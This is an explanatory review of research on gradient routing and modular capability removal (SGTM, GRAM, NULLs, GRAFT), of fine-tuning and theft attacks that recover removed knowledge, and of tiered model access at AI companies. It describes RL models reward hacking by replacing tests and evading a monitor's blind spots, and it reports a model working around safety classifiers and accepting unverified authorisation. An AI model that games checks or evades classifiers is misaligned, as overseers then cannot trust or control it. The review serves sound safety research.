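A module that has specialised on labelled data tends to learn from similar unlabelled data too, which Cloud and colleagues called absorption. In one demonstration, they trained a 303-million-parameter model on web text. Wherever the next token was "California", they let the gradient flow through only one of the numbers that each middle layer passes to the next. After training, "California" was the token most closely associated with that number, but Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento also ranked near the top, although the researchers had not restricted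 the gradient for those tokens.

Roland and colleagues propose that once labelled examples have made a module specialise, updates from similar unlabelled examples concentrate in that module. This could happen in two ways. An unlabelled virology paper should strongly activate the neurons that respond to virology, and so change their outgoing weights more than those of other neurons. The module may also already predict part of the paper's content, which leaves less for the core to learn, as with the sink neurons in NULLs. Roland and colleagues have not tested this explanation directly and list it as an open question.

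Cloud and colleagues tested absorption with missing labels on their 28-million-parameter model of children's stories. They hid the labels of a random share of the forest stories and trained on those stories as if they were ordinary ones. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* (Nardo, 2025) gives approximate figures for the results. With half the labels present, routing raised the loss on forest stories by about 0.5 and filtering raised it by about 0.3. With a quarter of the labels, the increases were about 0.25 and 0.15. Routing had the larger effect in both cases, but it lost much of that effect when labels were scarce.

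### The argument for routing over filtering

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Nardo used these results to make a general case for routing. If dangerous knowledge helps a capable model predict text that the developer wrongly considers safe, the model will learn that knowledge somewhere. After filtering, the model can store it only in the general weights. Routing adds a module that already holds related knowledge, and Nardo argues that the model then has "no pressure to duplicate dangerous information" elsewhere. This argument works only if the module is large enough to hold the knowledge and is active when the model reads the mislabelled text. In SGTM and GRAM, the module is inactive on text treated as definitely safe.

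Nardo also suggests making labels easier to obtain by having people mark dangerous documents at the source. Each category would have its own canary string, a distinctive sequence of characters developers can search for. A more detailed version would attach a record to each document giving the location of the dangerous passages, their category and the labeller's confidence. Such marking would help with documents from cooperative authors, but some older papers and documents from careless or malicious authors would remain unmarked. One commenter raised the more speculative concern that a model trying to influence its own training might recognise the strings and work out which of its weights an update would change.

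Another commenter on *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, who posts as "the gears to ascension", doubted that the knowledge would stay in the module. Gradients pass back through the module to earlier layers, which could gradually learn the same things. The commenter estimated about a 63% chance that the network would still learn the unwanted behaviour significantly better than it would under filtering.

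Sanderson objected that leading developers care about performance, and that routing had somewhat reduced general ability in the 2024 tests. He expected filtering to outperform routing once labels were nearly complete. He thought the main benefit of routing was that developers can use it in many cases where thorough filtering isn't feasible. The later experiments fit this claim better than the stronger one in the post's title.

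### Spanish stories without labels

Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaks into the general weights, using their 64-million-parameter model of English and Spanish stories. They moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled data, which also contained most of the English stories. They call the moved stories "undiscovered".

Filtering deteriorated quickly when even a few Spanish stories got through, while SGTM deteriorated much more slowly. When 1% of the Spanish went undetected, SGTM removed the language almost as well as a perfect filter, but the finished model was only about as good at English as the filtered model had been after 80% of its training.

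To measure how much knowledge of Spanish escaped the reserved weights, Shilov and colleagues also trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. With its reserved weights switched off, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The researchers call the ratio of 965,000 to 144 million, about 0.007, the leakage. Under filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because every missed token trains the model in the usual way.

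For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more. The LessWrong commenter feared that earlier layers would copy what the reserved weights learn. If they do, the effect was small here. But Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English, and even at 40%, most of the Spanish was labelled.

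Shilov and colleagues also looked for direct evidence of absorption. In a model trained with perfect labels, they measured how much a test story would change each group of weights if no gradients were masked. Spanish stories would have changed the reserved weights far more than English stories, as the hypothesis predicts, but the two languages would have changed the general weights by nearly the same amount. They suggest that the direction of an update may matter as well as its size, which would explain why so little Spanish ended up in the general weights.

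In a wider set of tests, they varied both the share of Spanish that a simulated classifier caught and the share of English it flagged by mistake. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering at most settings, particularly when the classifier caught 40% to 80% of it. This advantage disappeared when the classifier caught all of it. In every test, the undetected Spanish was in the unlabelled group and never in the text that SGTM treated as definitely English, so the experiments don't show what happens when a classifier confidently labels Spanish as English.

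### Biology in Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on Wikipedia using labels from a real classifier, including its errors. They trained 254-million-parameter models on 3.7 billion tokens and labelled each article with the topic that Wikipedia's own classification service rated most likely. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. An article about a disease could be labelled medicine and still contain plenty of biology, so they compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only the biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

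The table shows how much less computation an unfiltered model would have needed to do equally well on each group of subjects. A high figure is good for biology but bad for the other groups.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered-data models have negative figures on general subjects because they trained for the same number of steps on the remaining data, so their training included more history and geography.

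SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter while keeping more of the neighbouring subjects. Compared with the weak filter, it raised the removal of biology from 95% to 99% but lost much more medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues concede that filtering might be practical in a case like this. They expect filtering to be less reliable for frontier models, which may learn from the few examples a filter misses.

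The configuration in the table would also be a poor basis for access control, because the model did badly on biology even with its reserved weights on. An unfiltered model could have matched its biology performance with 85% less computation. A looser version, which let biology text update some of the shared weights, reduced that figure to 30%. With the reserved weights off, the looser version's figure was 88%, lower than either filter's.

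### GRAM with half the labels

Roland and colleagues ran the corresponding test for GRAM on scientific papers and code, with models of 400 million parameters. They removed the labels from half of the training text, including the general text. For each unlabelled batch, GRAM switched on the core and all four modules and updated them all. For filtering and LoRA, the researchers treated unlabelled text as core data.

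With all restricted domains switched off, GRAM had a forget performance of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, each with an uncertainty of 0.01. GRAM's core performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. A filtered model with perfect labels scored lower still on core data, at 0.92, probably because the restricted papers that the other models saw also helped them with general text.

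GRAM did not achieve this with its usual design. The researchers had to shrink the core MLP to 95% of the ordinary model's and each module to 1.25%, so that the core and four modules together were as large as an ordinary MLP. At this model size, a module had about 60 neurons per layer instead of 512. The researchers don't say why the change was necessary, but a likely reason is that half of all batches now ran with every module on, and smaller modules kept the core from depending on them too much, as it had when p_cr was 1.

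Roland and colleagues tested only the configuration with all four modules off, but access control also requires that a module work for the users allowed to have it. The results don't show how well the virology module works when it has had only half its labels, or whether unlabelled virology went into that module or one of the other three, since all four were active when the model trained on it. In their blog post, they write that unrelated modules learned "far less than the relevant modules" and cite the drop in performance when the modules are deleted. But deleting all four at once would produce the same drop whichever of them held the knowledge. A nuclear physics laboratory given its own module might therefore receive some virology knowledge with it.

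### How far GRAM beats filtering

Roland and colleagues call it striking that GRAM removed more capability than filtering, the ideal it was meant to match. But the filter in this comparison was weak. It let through every unlabelled document, so the filtered model trained on half of all the restricted text. A developer who knew that half the labels were missing would not have to use such a filter.

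The developer could instead train a classifier on the labelled half and use it to label the rest. This would probably be easy in this dataset, because the labels were missing at random, so the labelled virology papers were representative of the unlabelled ones, and a paper from a life-science archive looks very different from a web page or a program. Filtering with this classifier might come close to filtering with perfect labels, but nobody has compared GRAM with it.

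GRAM could use the same classifier, so it is best compared with filtering on the documents the classifier is unsure about. A filter must keep or discard each one. Routing lets the developer train on them without making that choice, and the Wikipedia results suggest that this can preserve some related knowledge that a strict filter would lose. The Spanish results suggest that routing also helps when only a small share of the restricted text gets through.

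But a real classifier doesn't miss documents at random. A classifier trained on journal articles might miss laboratory protocols, forum discussions or papers in another language because they differ from its training examples. A module trained on the same examples might also respond weakly to these documents, and absorption would then fail on the documents for which the developer most needs it. Roland and colleagues name non-random label errors as a subject for future research.

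### A monitor with blind spots

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied systematic errors at a later stage of training. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Models sometimes earn a high score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. A developer can use a monitor to penalise cheating, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

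Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of neurons, "retain" and "forget", to a finished model whose own weights stay frozen. Attempts that the monitor flags update only the forget set, and all other attempts update both. The model also trains on some tasks with only the retain set on, so that it works for users once the developer deletes the forget set after training.

In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers to reach a target value. It wrote code for both the solution and its test. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, by removing the check that it had used each number once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the replaced tests. Penalising flagged attempts stopped the model from replacing tests, but it removed the check on number use in about 26% of its attempts. Under GRAFT, the model replaced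 tests in up to 38% of attempts during training, but after the deletion it almost never cheated. Its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

The undetected kinds of cheating hardly appeared during training, so this result doesn't mean that the forget set had absorbed them. The model was already earning full marks by replacing tests, so training did little to encourage other kinds of cheating. Pretraining offers no equivalent protection, because the text is fixed and includes the mislabelled virology papers whatever the model does.

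Experiments with a 135-million-parameter model are more informative about absorption. In one of six simple environments, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is and earned extra reward for words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor never flagged "indeed". GRAFT reduced both detected and undetected cheating across the six environments. In some of them, the model kept using undetected cheats throughout training, so a lack of such attempts can't explain the reduction there.

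Ward and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of recorded coding sessions, a setup closer to pretraining. Half the sessions contained cheating, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. When prompted to cheat, the GRAFT model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered sessions cheated on about 30% of tasks. Without that prompt, most methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The researchers trained one model per method and tested each on 99 tasks.

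The labels for this experiment were a random sample, so the gaps in the fixed data were random. The systematic blind spots were in the RL experiments, where the model generates its own training data. A developer who pretrains on imperfectly labelled text has fixed data with systematic gaps.

Cheating may also be easier to absorb than virology. Replacing a test and removing a check are two forms of one tendency, so neurons that encourage one could plausibly encourage the other. But a labelled paper on herpes doesn't contain the facts in an influenza paper that the labelling missed, so absorption would require the virology module to learn new facts because it responds to the subject.

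Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory experiments, they did not see the strong separation of updates that Shilov and colleagues reported for the reserved weights. Another explanation is that the forget set already makes an undetected cheat likely, so training on that cheat changes the retain set little. They also warn that GRAFT can leave cheating in place if what the forget set learns from detected cases doesn't carry over to undetected ones.

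## Attempts to recover a removed capability

High loss on virology papers doesn't show whether a model lacks knowledge of virology or has that knowledge but doesn't use it. For example, further training that made a model give the word "virus" a low probability everywhere would raise its loss on those papers without removing any of its knowledge. To account for this when testing SGTM, Shilov and colleagues fitted a number for each token in the vocabulary and added it to the reduced model's score for that token before measuring loss. This correction cancels any blanket avoidance of certain words.

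To check for subtler suppression, researchers also try to recover the removed knowledge by fine-tuning. They train the model a little further on a small sample from the removed domain, then measure its loss on other texts from that domain. Suppose the sample contains papers on herpes but none on influenza. A model that never read any virology can pick up vocabulary and style from the sample, but few facts about influenza. If it then predicts influenza papers as well as a fully trained model does, those facts were probably already in its weights before fine-tuning.

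Every model improves somewhat in such a test because it learns from the sample. The improvement in a model trained on filtered data measures how much of the gain comes from the sample alone. If another model improves far more on the same sample, it probably still had knowledge that wasn't apparent before the test.

### A small sample against GRAM

For the children's stories, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 128 short passages from every removed topic. The table gives the compute ratios on those topics before and after fine-tuning.

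| Method | Forget | Elicited forget | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned copies of a filtered model | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

GRAM regained about as much capability as the filtered models, which had never been trained on stories about the removed topics and could learn only from the sample. Both remained well below 1. MaxEnt, the post-hoc unlearning method, ended within the margin of error of a model trained on every story.

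The stories are a weak test of MaxEnt, though, because it had hidden so little to begin with. The contrast is clearer in the 800-million-parameter models trained on papers and code, where MaxEnt started with a low forget score. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens per removed domain, roughly 1.3% of the domain's training text, and recorded the best result it reached. Filtering, GRAM and LoRA resisted recovery about equally well, while MaxEnt recovered to near the level of the all-data baseline, according to their blog post. The post shows the scores after fine-tuning only in a bar chart, without exact values, so GRAM and filtering can't be compared as precisely here as on the stories.

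The researchers tuned MaxEnt's main settings separately for each capability profile, so the comparison was fair. MaxEnt's weakness probably comes from starting with a model that has already learned the restricted material. Training can make such a model's predictions vague by disturbing the last steps of its computation, without removing the knowledge.

Other post-hoc methods have also failed in other ways. Ghosal and colleagues cite work in which quantization, which stores weights with less precision to save memory, brought back knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned. Shilov and colleagues cite studies that recovered such knowledge with jailbreaks, rephrased questions or fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Someone adapting a model for an ordinary purpose could therefore undo the unlearning by accident.

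GRAM's settings affect the forget score before an attack more than they affect how much the attack recovers. On the stories, fine-tuning raised the forget score by 0.09 when p_as was 0 and by 0.08 when it was 1. The score before the attack therefore already reflected most of what had leaked into the core.

Adding removable topics made GRAM somewhat easier to attack. With between 4 and 20 topics, performance on removed topics after elicitation ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 and tended to rise with the number of topics, while performance on the topics left on was about 0.9. With 20 topics, each had only a fifth as much text as with four, so a sample of the same size would cover five times as large a share of a topic's text.

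### The same sample against larger models

Roland and colleagues fine-tuned models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, on the same half-million-token sample. Fine-tuning considerably raised the score on removed domains in small models but made less difference in larger ones, whether the researchers had used filtering, GRAM or LoRA.

Much of this trend would be expected with a fixed sample. Larger models were trained on more restricted text, so the sample was a smaller part of what the all-data baseline was trained on. The shares in the table are calculated from the published sizes of the training sets.

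| Parameters | Training text per restricted domain | Sample as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 2.4 million tokens | 22% |
| 200 million | 10 million tokens | 5% |
| 800 million | 40 million tokens | 1.3% |
| 5 billion | 249 million tokens | 0.2% |

At the smallest size, the attacker has more than a fifth as much text on the subject as the developer used. At the largest size, the attacker has about one five-hundredth as much and also has to match a baseline that has learned far more.

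Anthropic's summary says that bypassing the protection became "relatively more difficult and expensive" as the models grew. The experiment supports "more difficult", if "relatively" means relative to a fully trained model of the same size. It didn't measure expense, because the researchers never increased the sample until the 5-billion-parameter model recovered. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text their filtered models needed to catch up, and found that larger models needed less in proportion to their pretraining. The two results are compatible, because an attacker with a fixed set of documents falls further behind as training sets grow, but might not if the set of documents grows too.

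Roland and colleagues describe their test, which used about half a million tokens, as a model of a limited adversary. They expect that someone with substantially more text or computation would recover part of the capability even from a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 300 million tokens, nearly 600 times as much, and nobody has attacked GRAM with a comparable amount. Whether half a million tokens is a realistic limit depends on the material. General virology papers are plentiful in public archives, including the one from which Roland and colleagues took their training data, but documents with dangerous instructions should be much harder to collect.

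### How much biology it takes to catch up

Shilov and colleagues measured recovery by how much text a model needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They then fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other articles until its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model trained on everything.

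A model treated with RMU, a post-hoc unlearning method, needed 13 million tokens of biology text to recover the removed capability. The SGTM and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. The full training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker would need about two-thirds of that amount to undo SGTM but only about a tenth to undo RMU.

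Obtaining the text is a greater obstacle for an attacker than the computation. The attack on SGTM used about 180 million tokens, including the non-biology half of the mixture, which is 5% of the 3.7 billion tokens in the training set. Filtering takes no more computation to reverse than SGTM. For an attacker who has the documents, restoring a subject takes far less computation than training a model from scratch.

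The SGTM model was slightly worse at general subjects than the filtered models, so it may have recovered slowly because it learned everything more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that were about as good at general subjects as the finished SGTM model. SGTM still took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model, and it resisted recovery better than the strictly filtered model for roughly the first 100 of some 350 steps.

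In the same check, the SGTM model's loss on biology fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's, and only later followed the same course. Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM may have removed some biology knowledge only superficially. If so, the loss before fine-tuning, on which SGTM did better than either filter, somewhat overstates how much SGTM had removed.

The increase in loss was spread over many biology tokens, each moderately harder to predict. This fits a real loss of knowledge better than the alternative explanation, that a few extremely improbable words raised the average while the rest of the subject remained intact.

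### Attacks on the Harry Potter sinks

Ghosal and colleagues attacked NULLs with prompts and fine-tuning. They tested their Harry Potter model with the sinks for the books switched off, and compared it with the model trained only on the web text.

In the first attack, a program searched for prompts that would make the model reproduce passages from the novels. A long enough prompt can make a model produce almost any text, so reproducing a passage is weak evidence that the model has memorized it. Ghosal and colleagues therefore measured the adversarial compression ratio, which is the length of the passage divided by the length of the shortest prompt found to produce it. If a prompt of 10 tokens yields a passage of 40, the ratio is 4, which suggests that most of the passage came from the model's weights. With the sinks off, NULLs had about the same ratio as the model that had never trained on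 the novels.

This is a more demanding test than an ordinary jailbreak because the search uses the model's gradients to improve the prompt. Someone who can only send messages to a hosted model can't access those gradients.

For the second attack, the researchers fine-tuned the models on part of the novels and measured their loss on held-out passages. One of the models was an ordinary model treated with NPO, a method applied after training that teaches a model to give the unwanted text a lower probability. Fine-tuning reversed NPO's effect within 10 steps. NULLs with the sinks off relearned the books at nearly the same pace as the model that had never been trained on them.

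MaxEnt, RMU and NPO work differently, and the three studies used different data and different measures of recovery. O'Brien and colleagues found that a fourth method, circuit breaking, also failed under fine-tuning. There is therefore stronger evidence that post-hoc unlearning is easy to reverse than there is for exactly how well any of the alternatives resists recovery.

### What different attackers can reach

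An anonymous user of a hosted model can send it text but can't change its weights. As long as the server keeps the virology module off, no prompt can draw on what that module holds. A jailbreak may still get past a refusal, but it can only elicit knowledge stored in the core. On the real data, the core alone predicted papers on some removed domains quite well. The user can also paste in the missing papers, or avoid the need for recovery by borrowing a vetted user's account.

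A customer who can fine-tune a hosted model on their own data has more power. Roland and colleagues' test fits this case best. Fine-tuning can't reactivate a module that is switched off, because the switch multiplies the module's output by zero, which makes the gradient for its weights zero and leaves them unchanged. The customer can only reteach the subject to the rest of the network. The developer can also inspect what the customer uploads, and a large collection of virology papers would be easy to notice.

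Fine-tuning on harmless data is enough to restore capabilities that some post-hoc methods suppress, and such data would not raise suspicion. GRAM should be safer against this because the module's contents are absent from the computation, but Roland and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on unrelated text.

The models in all three recovery studies were plain text predictors, whereas a commercial fine-tuning service would usually offer a model that has been through instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether instruction tuning would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. If the core learned something about the restricted domains during instruction tuning, an attacker would have more to recover.

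No one has tested what a partly recovered GRAM model can do. The fine-tuning tests on GRAM, SGTM and NULLs all measured loss, and none had the model answer questions or plan a project afterwards. A rise from 0.77 to 0.86 on stories about aliens is weak evidence about whether a similar rise on virology papers would help someone with laboratory work.

A thief who copies the weights with all the modules doesn't need fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues don't discuss theft, but they found that setting a module's switch to 1 restores performance in its domain to about the baseline's level, and a thief could set the switch too. Filtering protects better against theft, because a stolen copy of the filtered public model would contain no virology module to turn on. NULLs has the same weakness as GRAM if the sinks are only switched off. A thief who also had the code and knew a source's identifier could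 regenerate that source's selection of sinks.

A developer could limit the damage from theft by deleting the virology module from every copy of the model except those that serve vetted users. A thief would then have to steal one of the complete copies to get the module. LoRA adapters would allow the same precaution, since the developer can store them separately from the core model.

Deleting the modules also makes GRAM relevant to open-weight models. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* points out that users can remove a model's guardrails once its weights are public. They can't switch on a module that the developer never released. The newsletter reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named GRAM among the promising ways to make open-weight models safer. In its July 2026 position on these models, Anthropic wants safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed,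 but does not call for a ban on open-weight models as a category. In the same statement, Amodei worries that attackers could turn advances in biology into weapons much faster than others could prepare a defence.

The core keeps whatever it learned about a restricted subject from general text, so Roland and colleagues are too optimistic when they suggest that deleting modules before release could give the public models with "purely beneficial capabilities". People who download the model can also fine-tune it for as long as they like, on any data they can find, without the developer seeing, so tests that use half a million tokens per domain are a poor guide to what they might try. Before releasing such a model, a developer would need to test it with at least as much fine-tuning as O'Brien and colleagues used, and measure whether it could then help with dangerous tasks.

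## How capabilities are withheld from users of finished models today

Companies that sell access to frontier models already give vetted users more capabilities than other users. They mostly do this after pretraining, by changing the safeguards around a model, training it further, or checking who holds an account. The biosecurity filtering that OpenAI reported for its 2025 open-weight model aimed to reduce one capability during pretraining, but every user received the same model.

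### One Anthropic model under two names

Anthropic offers its strongest model in two forms, Claude Fable for everyone and Claude Mythos for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, released in September, the two share "identical model weights", so they have the same training and differ only in their safeguards. Fable's classifiers block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic relaxes some of these blocks for Mythos users. Version 5.2, released on 9 November, keeps this arrangement (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

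A blocked request goes to another model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when these models launched in June, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions that Fable 5's safeguards caught. With Fable 5.2, Opus 4.8 still answers the blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers the biology ones, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The substitute can be much weaker. The Decoder reported that Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and Opus 4.8 scored 40%.

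An anonymous user therefore gets the strongest model for translation and tax questions and an older one for risky subjects. This is already close to a capability profile, but the strongest model still answers any risky request that the classifier misses.

The classifiers also catch harmless requests. Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Because the model was better at hacking, Anthropic otherwise kept a wide safety margin and accepted that this would block some harmless work. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. But Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, so a vaccine laboratory that hasn't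 applied for vetting would get Opus 5 for much of its work.

Anthropic vets biologists and security teams through separate programmes. In June, The Decoder reported a plan to give selected researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards. The vaccine laboratory needs this combination, and Anthropic can provide it without changing the weights. In return for access, users of Mythos 5.2 must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

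Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for vulnerabilities. They don't need to be vetted, but they only get the scan results and can't ask the model arbitrary questions.

The system card for version 5.1 also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. In rare cases during Anthropic's internal use, it also worked around safety classifiers to finish a user's task.

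### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI varies both its safeguards and its models between users. When it introduced trusted access for GPT-5.3-Codex, it relied on training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and on classifiers that looked for suspicious activity. Security researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

In August 2026, OpenAI expanded the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks, such as testing whether an attacker could break into a company's network.

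At first, OpenAI gave the full cybersecurity capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, and that OpenAI intended to widen access through Daybreak Blue. By November it had only partly done so. The table summarises the rules on OpenAI's Daybreak help page.

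| User's access | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals only if the user's organisation also has Red approval | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

For the two Astra models, the tiers probably differ in their safeguards, not their weights. A programmer chooses the tier with a setting in each request, and OpenAI says this setting doesn't switch the user to another model.

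GPT-6 Cyber is a separate model, which Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*, identifies as a version of Astra. OpenAI trained it to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope a researcher sets, according to the company's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. OpenAI also claims that it beats Astra on most cybersecurity tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). If so, the extra training added skill as well as reducing refusals. OpenAI also built GPT-6 Cyber's predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, on a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

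This approach resembles branched training, except that Astra was already good at hacking before the extra training. Giving GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted users therefore keeps the added skill from the public, but only ordinary safeguards restrict public use of the skill Astra already had.

OpenAI also checks the people behind the accounts. According to an earlier OpenAI help page, an individual who applies for Daybreak Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. The key makes a vetted account harder to steal, but it can't stop a vetted user from passing on the answers. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red. Approved users still get standard refusals until they turn Daybreak on for a request, which follows the principle of least privilege more closely than permanent access would.

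None of these arrangements, as the two companies describe them, uses modules made removable during pretraining. Anthropic says that GRAM has not been applied to any production model and that "we're not sure it ever will be".

### Demand for access by capability

Security professionals have been asking for more precise safeguards than a single set for everyone. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them faced high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI says that thousands take part in Daybreak. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers still complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

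Safeguards can cancel out a model's improvement for ordinary users, as happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, the model exploited recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions in response. It acknowledges that these hinder some legitimate research and that the new model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026).

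This is good evidence that users want access by capability, but weaker evidence that they need modules, because a vetted user gains as much from a relaxed classifier as from a switched-on module. The difference matters more to the developer, because of jailbreaks. The most visible demand is also in cybersecurity, where removing GRAM's module took away relatively little capability. Biology would suit modules better, but there is less public evidence of demand there, mainly that Anthropic opened a verification programme and then expanded it.

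Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and its later classifiers blocked fewer requests. If that progress continues, a developer may see little reason to complicate pretraining with modules. But a new version of a model can weaken a safeguard that worked on the last one, which is an argument for modules. Infobae reports that in early tests both GPT-6.2 models resisted attempts to get round their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra, after which OpenAI adjusted the refusal limits.

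Comparing Fable with Mythos can't settle whether modules would work better, because both forms of the model have the withheld knowledge and neither shows what the model could do without it. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened, so the gap measures how much the safeguards lowered Fable's score on that test.

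### Adapters that refuse

Researchers outside the companies have proposed ways to lock individual capabilities of a finished model separately for each user. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) is meant to let a chatbot company sell capabilities such as mathematics or programming as add-ons to a basic subscription.

A Locket adapter makes the model refuse to use a capability it already has, whereas an adapter in branched LoRA training supplies a capability. The company trains a Locket adapter for each paid feature. When a customer who has paid only for mathematics sends a request, the system attaches the adapters for all the other paid features.

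To lock mathematics, He and colleagues train an adapter on both general text and mathematics questions. On general text, the training penalises any change from the original model's predictions. On mathematics questions, it rewards a fixed refusal message and penalises the correct answer. A model trained only this way would be easy to jailbreak, so they add latent adversarial training. For each question, they first search for a small change to the model's activations that would bring the correct answer back, then train the adapter to refuse even with that change in place. Jailbreak prompts also work by changing activations, so this should help against prompts that the researchers never tried.

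Combining adapters caused a new problem. Each one pushes the model towards refusing, and with several attached the model answered every prompt with "Sorry, sorry, sorry". He and colleagues solved this by limiting the combined push. If adapter *i* adds the table Δ*W*ᵢ to a layer's weights, the limit for that layer is

limit = τ · maxᵢ ‖Δ*W*ᵢ‖

The double bars stand for the spectral norm, which is the most a table can stretch any input, and τ is a constant. If the sum of the attached tables has a larger norm than the limit, the system scales the sum down to the limit. For example, if τ is 1, the strongest adapter has a norm of 2, and the sum has a norm of 3, the system multiplies the sum by two thirds to bring its norm down to 2. Roland and colleagues saw similar interference when they switched on four knowledge adapters at once. The same limit might help there, although scaling down an adapter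 that holds knowledge could also weaken that knowledge.

He and colleagues report that the locked models refused 100% of requests for locked features and lost at most 7% of their usefulness on unlocked ones, and that at most 5% of attacks succeeded. Their strongest attacker could develop prompts on a copy of the locked model but could send only text to the real one. They excluded fine-tuning, which had unlocked earlier password-locked models.

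A company that sells access to a model's mathematical ability can tolerate an attack that works one time in twenty, but that rate would be far too high for instructions on growing a pathogen, since an attacker can keep trying. Locket is also more dangerous than GRAM when a software error leaves a component off. Without the Locket adapter, the user gets the full capability, whereas without the GRAM module, a vetted user loses it.

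### Reducing the computation available to a user

In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) take the principle of least privilege more literally. They define a user's privilege as the set of computations the model can carry out while answering, and they reduce this privilege by simplifying the model's tables of weights.

They replace a table *W* with the product of two tables, *B* and *A*, and train the result so that the operator can use only part of it. With the privilege set to *g*, the layer uses

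*W*(*g*) = *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂ + … + *B*_g*A*_g

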